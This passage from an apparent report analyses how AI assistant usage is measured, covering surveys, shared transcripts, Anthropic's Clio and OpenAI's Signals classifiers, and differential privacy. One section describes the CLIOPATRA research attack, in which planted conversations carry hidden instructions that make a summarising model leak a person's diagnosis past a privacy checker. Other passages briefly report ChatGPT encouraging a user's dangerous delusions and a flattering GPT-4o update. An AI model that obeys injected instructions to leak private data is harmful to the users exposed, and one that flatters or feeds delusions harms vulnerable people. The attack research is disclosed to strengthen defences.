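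Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, changed the claim further in August 2025 in an essay about AI systems that seem conscious, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025). To support his argument that assistants already have convincingly empathetic personalities, he cited a *Harvard Business Review* "survey of 6000 regular AI users" as finding that companionship and therapy were the most common use. Zao-Sanders describes reading posts and articles, not polling 6,000 people as that wording suggests, and a rating of usefulness and impact is not a count of users. Three days later, in the Fortune story *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about 'AI psychosis'*, Nolan (2025) repeated the survey of 6,000 as a fact in its own right.

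That October, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at the University of Cambridge told policymakers that the top three uses were companionship, therapy and daily life guidance, "outpacing traditional productivity tasks". But Zao-Sanders had counted companionship and therapy as one use, and his third was "finding purpose", which the school left out. His ranking of narrow uses also can't show that emotional uses outpace productivity tasks as a group, because many lower-ranked productivity tasks could together be more common.

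Researchers have relied on the rankings too. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that work on AI safety neglects addiction and the loss of skills. They call the rankings "surveys" and cite them to support the idea that the type and volume of use should help decide which risks matter. They may well be right about the neglect, but the rankings don't measure volume.

Some people used the result despite doubting the method. In *The Rise of Synthetic Intimacy*, Solis (2025) called the method subjective and disputed the accuracy of the findings. He then proposed to set that aside and "have fun", and concluded that AI was now an "emotional anchor".

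Some corrections go too far the other way. An article from United Nations University calls it a "myth" that AI is becoming our therapist and companion, citing OpenAI's figure of 1.9%, which is a share of messages rather than users.

### Conversations shared by link

Shared transcripts let researchers read the conversations themselves instead of relying on people's accounts in forum posts. ChatGPT and several other assistants let users create a public link to a conversation, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves web pages, has copies of many of the linked pages.

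The Washington Post analysed 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to August 2025. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* reports the Post's conclusion that people mostly went to ChatGPT for "advice and companionship", not to get work done. In beSpacific's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much*, a lawyer summarises the same analysis as showing that most people were looking for specific information. Both descriptions can be true if "advice" includes factual answers, such as how long to boil an egg, but then the Post's conclusion is weak evidence about companionship.

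*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection from the same archive, gives a different impression. It covers 142,808 shared conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The researchers used a language model to assign each user message to one of 24 topics, then combined the topics into seven groups. Seeking information was the largest group, at 39.6%, while technical help made up 12.4% and "other/unknown" 19%. On a test of 100 English messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' final labels 82% of the time.

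The 39.6% appears to be a simple average of the five assistants' percentages, which gives Claude, with 946 conversations, as much weight as ChatGPT, with 102,740. The figure is 34.2% for ChatGPT and 63.3% for Perplexity, which works much like a search engine. Weighting each assistant by its number of turns would lower the overall figure to about 36%.

The ChatGPT conversations in *ShareChat* run from May 2023 to August 2025, which covers the Post's entire period. Because the sources and dates overlap so much, the contrast between "advice and companionship" and "seeking information" probably comes more from how the conversations were categorized than from differences in the conversations themselves.

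Shared conversations are a selected group. The user has to create a link, and the link usually has to appear somewhere public before the archive saves the page and a researcher finds it. Yan and colleagues expect people to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. A funny answer or a useful piece of code is more likely to reach researchers than a routine translation or a conversation about an affair.

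*ShareChat* reports signs of selective sharing in its data. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of its user messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record them. Shared conversations were also longer, averaging 4.6 turns to WildChat's 1.6. But selective sharing is only one possible reason for these differences. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both collections, warns that comparisons between them also reflect differences in geography and model versions. WildChat's users are also an unusual group, because they were looking for free access to ChatGPT.

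Not everyone who shared a conversation meant to publish it. In 2025 Google turned out to be listing shared ChatGPT conversations in its search results. Fortune (2025) reported that users had to opt in and saw a notice about search engines, yet some of the conversations were highly personal. OpenAI withdrew the feature because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a much larger set, copied by a researcher, that included discussions of confidential contracts and users' relationships. 404 Media's follow-up, *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, reported that anyone could still read many more on the Internet Archive.

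These accidents make the transcripts somewhat more representative, because some come from people who thought they were sending a link to one friend. But the accidents also weaken the case for using the transcripts. Yan and colleagues remove names and other identifying details, and they defend their collection on the ground that users shared the conversations voluntarily. Those users did click "share", but many probably didn't expect strangers to study what they wrote.

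Even a random sample of shared links wouldn't show how many people use an assistant for a given purpose, because most links don't identify the user. *ShareChat* reports the number of users only for Perplexity, where 4,763 people account for 17,305 conversations.

Transcripts are more useful than forum posts for studying what happens inside a conversation. Yan and colleagues used them to check whether each assistant had done what the user wanted, and found that Claude fully met 88% of requests and Perplexity 67%. A forum post would rarely include enough of the conversation to judge this.

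### Press stories and single cases

Nolan's story in Fortune also mentions Eugene Torres, a New York accountant whom the New York Times had written about. He had a mental health crisis after long conversations in which ChatGPT made dangerous suggestions, including that he could fly. If the account is accurate, this one case proves that such a thing can happen. Unlike a percentage, a detailed account can also show the order of events and where someone might have stepped in.

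A case like this doesn't show how often such crises happen. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one each year, there would be 800 cases a year, or about two a day, which is enough for newspapers to run a new story every morning. They could run just as many if such crises were 100 times as common, because the number of stories depends on how many reporters are looking and how many editors are still interested.

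A single case also cannot establish what caused a crisis. Among 800 million people, many will have a mental health crisis in any year, and some of them will have been using ChatGPT heavily beforehand. The conversations may have caused or worsened the crisis, or the person may have talked to the assistant so much because they were already unwell. A transcript can help distinguish these possibilities, especially if the delusion first appears in the assistant's replies. A clinical case report, in which a doctor describes a patient, can add the patient's history. Neither shows what would have happened to the same person without the assistant.

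Forum posts can provide many small case studies, with details that a yes-or-no survey question about "emotional support" would miss. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts about mental health, found people using ChatGPT for support between therapy appointments. Some asked it to imitate a particular treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. When its answers on mental health became more generic, some reworded their prompts to get the old kind of help back.

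Posts can also give early warning, because a change in how often people write about a use may be informative even when the number of posts doesn't show how common that use is. Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Part of such a rise could come from other topics fading, since every other topic's share goes up when posts about login problems die out. But that would not easily explain why the rise began when it did, while the release of a model that people found warmer would. The new model could have made emotional use more common, or only made people more likely to write about it.

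The researchers also built a monitoring method that detects the increase by October 2024 when run on the old posts. GPT-4o's behaviour became a public issue only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model extremely flattering. This is an easy test, because the researchers already knew what had happened when they designed the method. They now run it daily on new posts, and a harder test is whether it can detect the next such change without raising many false alarms.

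Zao-Sanders makes a similar case for his own method. A few months after his 2025 ranking, headlines appeared about "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop during long use of a chatbot. He attributes the headlines not to millions of cases but to profound effects on a few people, some of whom described their experience on Reddit. This is a good argument for reading forums, but also a reason not to rank uses by what turns up there.

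## How companies analyse conversation logs without reading them

Providers have records of conversations that surveys and forum posts reveal only indirectly, but their staff can't just read them all. Users send millions of messages a day, many of which contain private details and some of which would distress a reader. Providers therefore have language models read the messages, and show researchers only totals or descriptions of groups. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, forms groups based on what it finds in the conversations, while OpenAI sorts each message into categories that its researchers wrote in advance.

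### How Clio forms its groups

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. The first is to pick conversations at random, so each is equally likely to be chosen. The second is to pick Claude's replies at random and keep the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations. Anthropic used the first method for its 2024 ranking of uses and the second for its comparison of languages.

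A small, cheap model then answers a set of questions about each conversation. Some questions, such as which language the user wrote in, have short answers that Clio tallies. The most important question, about the user's overall request, is open-ended. The model answers it in at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, locations, other personal details and all proper nouns.

Another program turns each of these summaries into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A person has to choose k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would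 help people who misuse Claude judge how much they could do before their conversations formed a visible group.

A larger model names and describes each group, using 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest ones from outside so that the name captures what sets the group apart. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation. Finally, a model arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore on a map.

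Anthropic illustrates the hierarchy with conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. One person wanted a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", inside a broader group about social media content, inside a top-level group about digital marketing. The top level can be too broad to be informative. Clio put both a philosophical question about what is real and a technical one about training a language model under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

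Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so expense is no reason for a provider not to do it.

### How OpenAI sorts messages

OpenAI's system labels individual messages. *Download data and methodology*, which OpenAI published with the first release of its Signals data, describes the steps. A language model strips personal details from the text, and the system separates the text from the user's account. A second model, gpt-5-mini, then labels the message. It is also given up to 10 earlier messages from the same conversation, because "make it shorter" could refer to a poem or a contract. The system cuts each message off at 5,000 characters.

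Several classifiers label each message. One decides whether the user is asking for information, asking for a task or just expressing something, and another matches the message to a list of work activities. For its figures on work, OpenAI gives a model very short instructions to decide whether the last user message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". The instructions include a request to rewrite a complaint to a human resources department as an example of work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. The model has to guess from the text, so a parent and a paid tutor who ask the same algebra question will usually get the same label.

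The topic classifier chooses among 24 labels, including "other" and "unclear", which OpenAI folds into seven published topics.

| Published topic | Labels the classifier chooses from |
|---|---|
| Writing | Editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing or communication; translation; arguments or summaries; fiction |
| Practical guidance | How-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
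| Seeking information | Specific information; products to buy; cooking and recipes |
| Technical help | Mathematical calculation; data analysis; computer programming |
| Multimedia | Creating an image; analysing an image; generating or finding other media |
| Self-expression | Greetings and chitchat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role-play |
| Other/unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

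The prompt includes examples that show how to classify many borderline cases. "I'm feeling worried" goes under relationships and personal reflection, but a request for tips on reducing stress goes under health, which is part of practical guidance. Asking ChatGPT to be one's girlfriend counts as role-play. A question about what to do for a tenth anniversary goes under relationships and personal reflection, while a request for anniversary present ideas goes under creative ideas. Each choice is defensible, but another team could classify these messages differently and report quite different totals. OpenAI published the prompts, so outsiders can see how it defined the categories.

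For OpenAI's 2025 paper, researchers drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each. For Signals, they drew messages directly, so long conversations count for more. For the invented assistant described earlier, the paper's method would put emotional support at 0.5% and the Signals method at about 2%, even with the same classifier and users.

### Discovery against counting

Clio found one cluster of people using Claude as the game master for tabletop role-playing games, and another of people modelling traffic flow. OpenAI's classifier would put the games under role-play and the traffic modelling under programming, data analysis or something else, depending on the wording. No published table would mention tabletop games or traffic flow.

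Clio's groups are much better evidence that people discuss a topic than of how often they discuss it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Small differences in the wording of the model's summaries can split one topic across several groups, and Clio merges some groups that are too small to release. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a group about tax grows between two runs, more people may have asked about tax, or Clio may have drawn the group's boundary differently.

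Using the same categories every month makes the results comparable, but it can hide changes within a category. If programmers stop asking ChatGPT to fix single errors and start asking it for whole applications, the share of programming messages could stay flat. The classifier will also tend to give a new kind of use the nearest existing label, since its prompt describes "other" as a category that should be rare. A provider that switches to a new classifier model has to relabel old messages too, or the switch itself could look like a change in use.

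Anthropic recommends using fixed classifiers to measure how common something is and clusters to see what each category contains. Clio can do both, since it can tally answers to multiple-choice questions.

In either design, a badly worded question can produce a false finding, because a model that has to answer will do so even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. Someone asks for book recommendations, and Claude concludes that they dislike running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. The model that names the groups may then make the fault sound worse, for example by labelling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

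These mistakes are hard to catch when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams used the tool. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over weeks, but each new attempt by an outsider would have needed another privacy review, so the teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat has more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one question's results from the data it gave a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

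### Checking the labels

People had to read some conversations to validate Clio. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations, but this describes its use for research. Separately, a small number of staff can read conversations for limited purposes, and Anthropic's raters read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones left out some requests from long conversations on several topics. In a further check of 5,904 assignments to groups, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong in the group Clio had chosen.

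Anthropic also tested the whole system on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and grouped them without the topic labels, then matched each group to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations in the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. Anthropic thinks the score was lower partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples.

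The 94% figure is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations into topics already defined for it, but weaker evidence that it can discover topics itself. When Clio created its own top-level groups, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a group that also covered fixing technology problems. Claude wrote the test conversations from short descriptions of a subject, so they were probably tidier than real ones.

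The test topics were also about equally common, unlike real uses. If 6% of conversations are assigned to the wrong topic and spread evenly over the others, each of 20 equally common topics gains as many as it loses, so the measured shares stay correct. But a topic with only 0.5% of conversations would keep 0.47% and gain about 0.31% from the others, so its measured share would be almost 0.8%. The accuracy tests covered only what conversations were about, and Anthropic says nobody should cite them to support groupings based on a user's emotional state or Claude's behaviour.

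OpenAI checked its classifiers against human labels on WildChat conversations. In its 2025 paper, the human labellers agreed with one another more about whether a message was for work than about its topic. Topics are harder to label because there are more categories to choose from and many messages fit two. OpenAI counts a request for an apology email to one's boss as personal writing, for example, but someone could reasonably call it advice about a relationship. WildChat is also an imperfect substitute for ChatGPT's own traffic. The outside teams that used it to prepare for Claude's traffic had the same problem.

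False flags inflate the measured share of a rare use, as they did for the invented assistant, and real classifiers also miss some true cases. Suppose a use makes up 2% of messages, and the classifier catches 90% of true cases but wrongly flags 2% of all other messages. In a sample of 100,000 messages, it finds 1,800 of the 2,000 true cases and wrongly flags 1,960 of the other 98,000 messages. The measured share is therefore about 3.8%, nearly double the true share, and more than half of the flagged messages are mistakes.

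A researcher who knows both error rates can undo the damage:

true share = (measured share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the true share works out to (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 2%. But the result depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate were 1.5%, the true share would be 2.6%, and if it were 2.5%, the true share would be 1.4%. To measure a 2% false-flag rate to within half a point, people would have to label about 3,000 messages from outside the category.

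These errors distort trends less than levels. If the use doubled from 2% to 4% of messages, the same classifier would show a rise from 3.8% to 5.5%. The direction would be right, but the percentage growth would appear less than half as large as it was.

### Differential privacy

Leaving small categories out of a table doesn't always hide them. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the table omits the last category, anyone can work out that it holds one conversation. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or a small group.

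Differential privacy deals with such deductions by adding calibrated random noise to published totals. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one message, and call the process that produces the published tables M. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probability of getting a given set of tables must be almost the same with or without the message. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

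For version 1.0 of Signals, OpenAI set ε to 2 and δ to one divided by the number of messages sent in the period. Apart from the tiny allowance for δ, this meant that no result could be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely with a given message as without it. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular message was in the data could use the tables to raise that estimate to about 7% at most, while someone who started at 50% could raise it to at most 88%.

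The amount of noise depends on how much one message can change the tables. OpenAI planned 24 sets of figures, but one message could affect only 21 of them, since it can't come from both India and the United States. In each set it could add to one count, with a weight of at most 1.5. (The weights correct for changes over time in how OpenAI sampled messages.) The combined effect, which statisticians call the sensitivity and write as Δ, is the square root of the sum of the squares:

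Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI then added a random number to each count, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The value of σ has to be large enough to satisfy

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. OpenAI calculated the published shares from the noisy counts.

Sampling gives some protection by itself, because most messages are never in the data. If OpenAI samples a fraction s of messages, it can replace ε in the formula for σ with ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s), and δ with δ/s, and keep the original privacy guarantee. If the 100,000 messages sampled in a month are one in 1,000 of those sent, the ε in the formula rises from 2 to about 8.8, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from about 18 messages to about 4.

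The privacy noise is very small compared with other errors. For a topic with 2,000 of the month's 100,000 messages, random sampling gives a standard deviation of about 44 messages, and the classifier in the example above would inflate the count by 1,760. Privacy noise is therefore not a good reason to doubt OpenAI's global figures. It matters more for small cells, such as a rare topic in a small US state, where the true count might be 5.

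OpenAI's technical document guarantees privacy only for individual messages, although its methodology page says that the noise hides the presence of "any single individual (or small group)". For several messages from one person, the guaranteed limits multiply. With 10 messages, ε becomes 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the guarantee is practically worthless. The real risk is probably far lower, because a random sample will rarely include many messages from the same person. Differential privacy also protects only what a company publishes, not what its own systems store or process.

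These settings belong to version 1.0, which covered messages up to December 2025. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists the current release as version 3.0. That release runs to September 2026 and has its own data dictionary, so its tables, weights and value of ε may differ.

### Can a summary leak a secret?

Anthropic said it did not use differential privacy in Clio because noise is easy to add to a count but hard to add to a sentence. Instead, it applied several imperfect safeguards in sequence. In its own test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

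*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, presents a way to write descriptions of groups of conversations with formal privacy guarantees. A model first extracts keywords from each conversation, and a noisy clustering method groups the conversations. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps only the most common words. A model then writes the description from those words alone. A name that appears in one conversation is very unlikely to be kept, so the protection doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave names out.

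Google has since applied the method to requests for AI-generated images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to ones made without the privacy protection. But Urania covers fewer of the topics in the data than an unprotected system. The reason may be that descriptions built from common words are clear but leave out rarer subjects, which is a serious drawback in a tool meant to find unexpected uses. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer strict privacy guarantees, including a version of Urania with a hierarchy of groups.

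Anthropic's test measured accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied a deliberate attack. The attacker knows a few facts about someone and plants conversations that resemble that person's. If the planted conversations are grouped with the real one, hidden instructions in them can make the model that writes the group's description reveal more than it should. Kairouz also helped create Urania, a rival design that the findings support, but the team reported the attack to Anthropic and published detailed results.

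The attack targeted a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system. The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, mixed in with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, and the attacker knew each person's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the attacker could name the person's disease with near certainty in up to 65% of cases. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the figure was 17%. In a sample of 100,000 conversations it fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms, because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the right group.

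Most worryingly, the model that scores descriptions for privacy flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score, often with the explanation that age, gender and symptoms are too general to identify anyone. That is true of each detail alone, but together they can identify one person.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was working on better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned a privacy lab at Imperial College London to audit its pilot with outside teams. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit and the group descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish. They failed to identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description resembled the project's own wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum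 group size substantially.

The audit didn't test planted conversations. Anthropic considers planting them possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance. The conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic, form a group, and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outside researchers changes this, because a researcher or an acquaintance could know a study's design beforehand. They also note that malicious users reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

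Anthropic has the stronger argument about attacks on a particular person, because the victim's own conversation has to be in the sample and an attacker can't arrange that. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on any single conversation fails at least 999 times in 1,000, however many conversations the attacker plants. The researchers have the stronger argument about the design, because an attacker who would accept anyone's secret doesn't need a particular person in the sample, and the automated checker can't be relied on to stop a leak. Anthropic's staff did read every group description before the pilot teams received them, but the researchers also built a version of the attack that disguises the secret as a harmless request.

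OpenAI's fixed labels leave less room for this kind of leak because a table of percentages contains no free text that could reveal a diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could still use planted messages to push a rare combination of labels over OpenAI's minimum of 100 users, but they haven't tried it. They did test an attack on Urania. With ε at 25, a much weaker privacy setting than the one in Signals, the share of the attacker's confident guesses that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. With ε at 50, it rose to between 58% and 100%.

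## What company logs show and what they leave out

Many claims about how people use ChatGPT come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper OpenAI published in September 2025. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts and had a model classify one message from each. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Among the three topics that made up nearly 80% of use, practical guidance stayed at around 29% over the year, writing fell from 36% to 24%, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, according to Search Engine Journal.

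The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT more than tripled, even though their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%. Total traffic grew nearly sixfold, to more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

### ChatGPT up to September 2026

Version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data, released in October 2026, covers 1 million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its spreadsheets.

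| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, mainly because writing shrank. Multimedia, which is mostly about images, more than quadrupled.

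These figures are also shares, although a headline such as *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) could be read as reporting a drop in the number of requests. The number of work messages fell only if total traffic grew by less than 60% over the 26 months, and it grew far more than that in the first year alone. Even technical help, which lost two-thirds of its share, probably gained messages. OpenAI gave only shares and rankings in version 1.0 of the Signals files, so if the format hasn't changed, nobody outside the company can use them to work out the size of that gain.

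The share of ChatGPT use that is for work could fall because newer users are more casual, or because existing users find more to do with it at home. The 2025 paper attributed most of the change to existing users, because the share fell even among people who had joined at the same time. But the same pattern would appear if long-standing users moved their work to accounts their employers pay for, which neither the paper nor Signals covers.

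In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is evidence that people come to rely on ChatGPT more. The doubling in kinds of task is weaker evidence, because OpenAI counts every kind a person has ever tried, so the number can't go down.

The share of messages about work also differs by plan. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a paid plan. The overall share of work messages therefore depends partly on how many messages come from each plan. It would fall if free use grew fastest, even if nobody on any plan changed their habits.

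The October release also has new data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). The activities come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) puts decisions at 21.6% of American work requests. O*NET's group for making decisions and solving problems is very broad, and includes "Edit written materials or documents", one of the most ordinary uses of ChatGPT. If Rijo's figure is for that whole group, much of it may be proofreading rather than people leaving decisions to ChatGPT.

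### Why OpenAI's two sets of figures disagree

The 2025 paper and Signals cover some of the same months, and OpenAI says it used the same prompts for both, but their results differ.

| Share of messages | 2025 paper | Signals 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside work, mid-2024 | 53% (June) | 48.4% (July) |
| Outside work, latest figure | 73% (June 2025) | 67.8% (September 2026) |
| Seeking information, latest figure | 24% (mid-2025) | about 20% (autumn 2026) |

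The paper put use outside work at 73% in June 2025, but in Signals it was still below that level in September 2026. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) says work's share declined steadily through 2025, so the Signals figure for June 2025 was probably below 67.8%, at least five points lower than the paper's. The figures for information seeking also differ. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five now seeks information and that the increase is smaller than earlier data showed.

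OpenAI's documentation for version 1.0 doesn't explain the difference. Chance can't explain it either, because the standard error on a share of 32% is about 0.05 percentage points with a million messages. The noise added for privacy is also far too small to account for it.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI's sampling for Signals gives long conversations more weight than the paper's did. If work conversations are longer than others, Signals will show a larger share of work. They would need to be about 20% longer to raise that share from the paper's 47% in June 2024 to Signals' 51.6% in July, and about 28% longer to raise it from 27% to 32.2%. Both are plausible, since someone revising a report usually sends several messages. People looking up a fact often send only one, so the same change in sampling would lower the share for seeking information, which did fall.

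The pool of users also differs. OpenAI removes people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of having their data used for training, so a sample drawn in 2026 from the messages of July 2024 can't include someone who deleted their account in 2025. Signals covers only accounts with a declared adult age, which leaves out adults who never gave their age. Rijo notes that version 3.0 restated earlier months after OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million. Anyone who joins the paper's figures to those in Signals will get a jump that doesn't reflect a change in what users do. They could conclude that work use recovered after mid-2025, although each series shows it falling.

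### What people use Claude for

For its Economic Index reports, Anthropic uses a model to match each Claude conversation to a task in O*NET, then adds up the tasks by occupation. The "coding share" usually cited for Claude is the share of conversations matched to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations.

| Data from | Computer and mathematical tasks | Ten most common tasks combined | Personal use |
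|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | 21% | |
| March 2025 | 40% | | |
| August 2025 | 36.9% | 23% | |
| November 2025 | 34% | 24% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Spring 2026 | | | about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |

The figures up to November 2025 come mostly from Anthropic (2026) in its January report. The August coding share is from The Information.

In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai, its chat product, had fallen by 18% since August. An 18% fall from 36.9% would leave about 30%, but the same report puts the share at 35%, slightly higher than in November. Coding is clearly less dominant than at its peak in March 2025, but these figures don't show whether its share was still falling in early 2026.

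Work's share of use was about 46% in both November and February, unlike on ChatGPT, where use moved away from work. Personal use rose by seven points as coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students being on holiday during the week it sampled, and says that new sign-ups were bringing in more casual users.

Anthropic's spring figures don't continue the rise. If people used Claude equally every day, the weekday and weekend figures would average about 39%. The true average is probably lower, because people use Claude less for work at weekends and so probably use it less in total on those days. That puts the spring figure between the November and February figures, with no clear trend.

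Anthropic's June report also used a new classifier that sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of the results in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks. The difference from February's 35% doesn't necessarily mean that coding halved, because the two classifiers can count the same conversation differently. If a programmer asks why a function fails and Claude explains the reason, the new classifier can count an explanation where the old one counted a programming task. Explanations were the most common result, at 17% of conversations.

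### Why ChatGPT and Claude look so different

OpenAI and Anthropic published studies on the same day in September 2025. The Information compared their figures for coding, which made up 4.2% of use on ChatGPT and 36.9% on Claude. Part of this almost ninefold gap comes from how the companies count rather than from differences between the products.

OpenAI's 4.2% covers only messages labelled as computer programming, while Anthropic's 36.9% covers everything matched to a group of occupations whose work also includes data analysis, mathematics and fixing a colleague's computer. OpenAI's wider category of technical help is a fairer comparison, but it made up only 13.5% of messages even in July 2024, before most of its decline.

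Computer tasks had fallen to 6.7% of American work requests on ChatGPT by autumn 2026, according to Rijo, but this share is hard to compare with Anthropic's figures even when both companies use O*NET. OpenAI matches messages to activities, while Anthropic matches conversations to tasks and then to occupations. For example, OpenAI's instructions classify a question about whether Python or JavaScript is better for a beginner as an activity about evaluating technologies, which is in a different group from programming. Under Anthropic's method, the same question could easily count as a software developer's task.

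The difference between counting messages and counting conversations explains little of the gap in coding shares. The 2025 paper took one message from each conversation, so its shares are already close to conversation shares. Even with generous allowances for wider categories, Claude's coding share would be about three times ChatGPT's. The remaining difference must come mostly from who uses each assistant and what they use it for.

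There is good evidence that Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. On ChatGPT, people with typically feminine names send more than half of the messages. Anthropic's respondents aren't representative even of Claude users, because the sample left out infrequent users and some people are keener to answer surveys, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

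The effect of a product on how people use AI can't be fully separated from the effect of who uses it, because people choose a product for what it does well. A programmer may write code with Claude and ask ChatGPT about a rash. Each company's logs would show only part of that person's AI use. So an average ChatGPT user who switched to Claude wouldn't necessarily write more code.

For personal use, definitions explain more of the gap. ChatGPT's share of use outside work is 67.8%, compared with 42% personal use for Claude in February 2026. OpenAI's classifier only distinguishes work from everything else, so it counts a student's essay as outside work, while Anthropic counts coursework separately. Adding coursework to personal use gives 54% for Claude, which narrows the gap from 26 points to 14. Measuring ChatGPT use by conversation would probably raise its figure by a few points and widen the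 gap.

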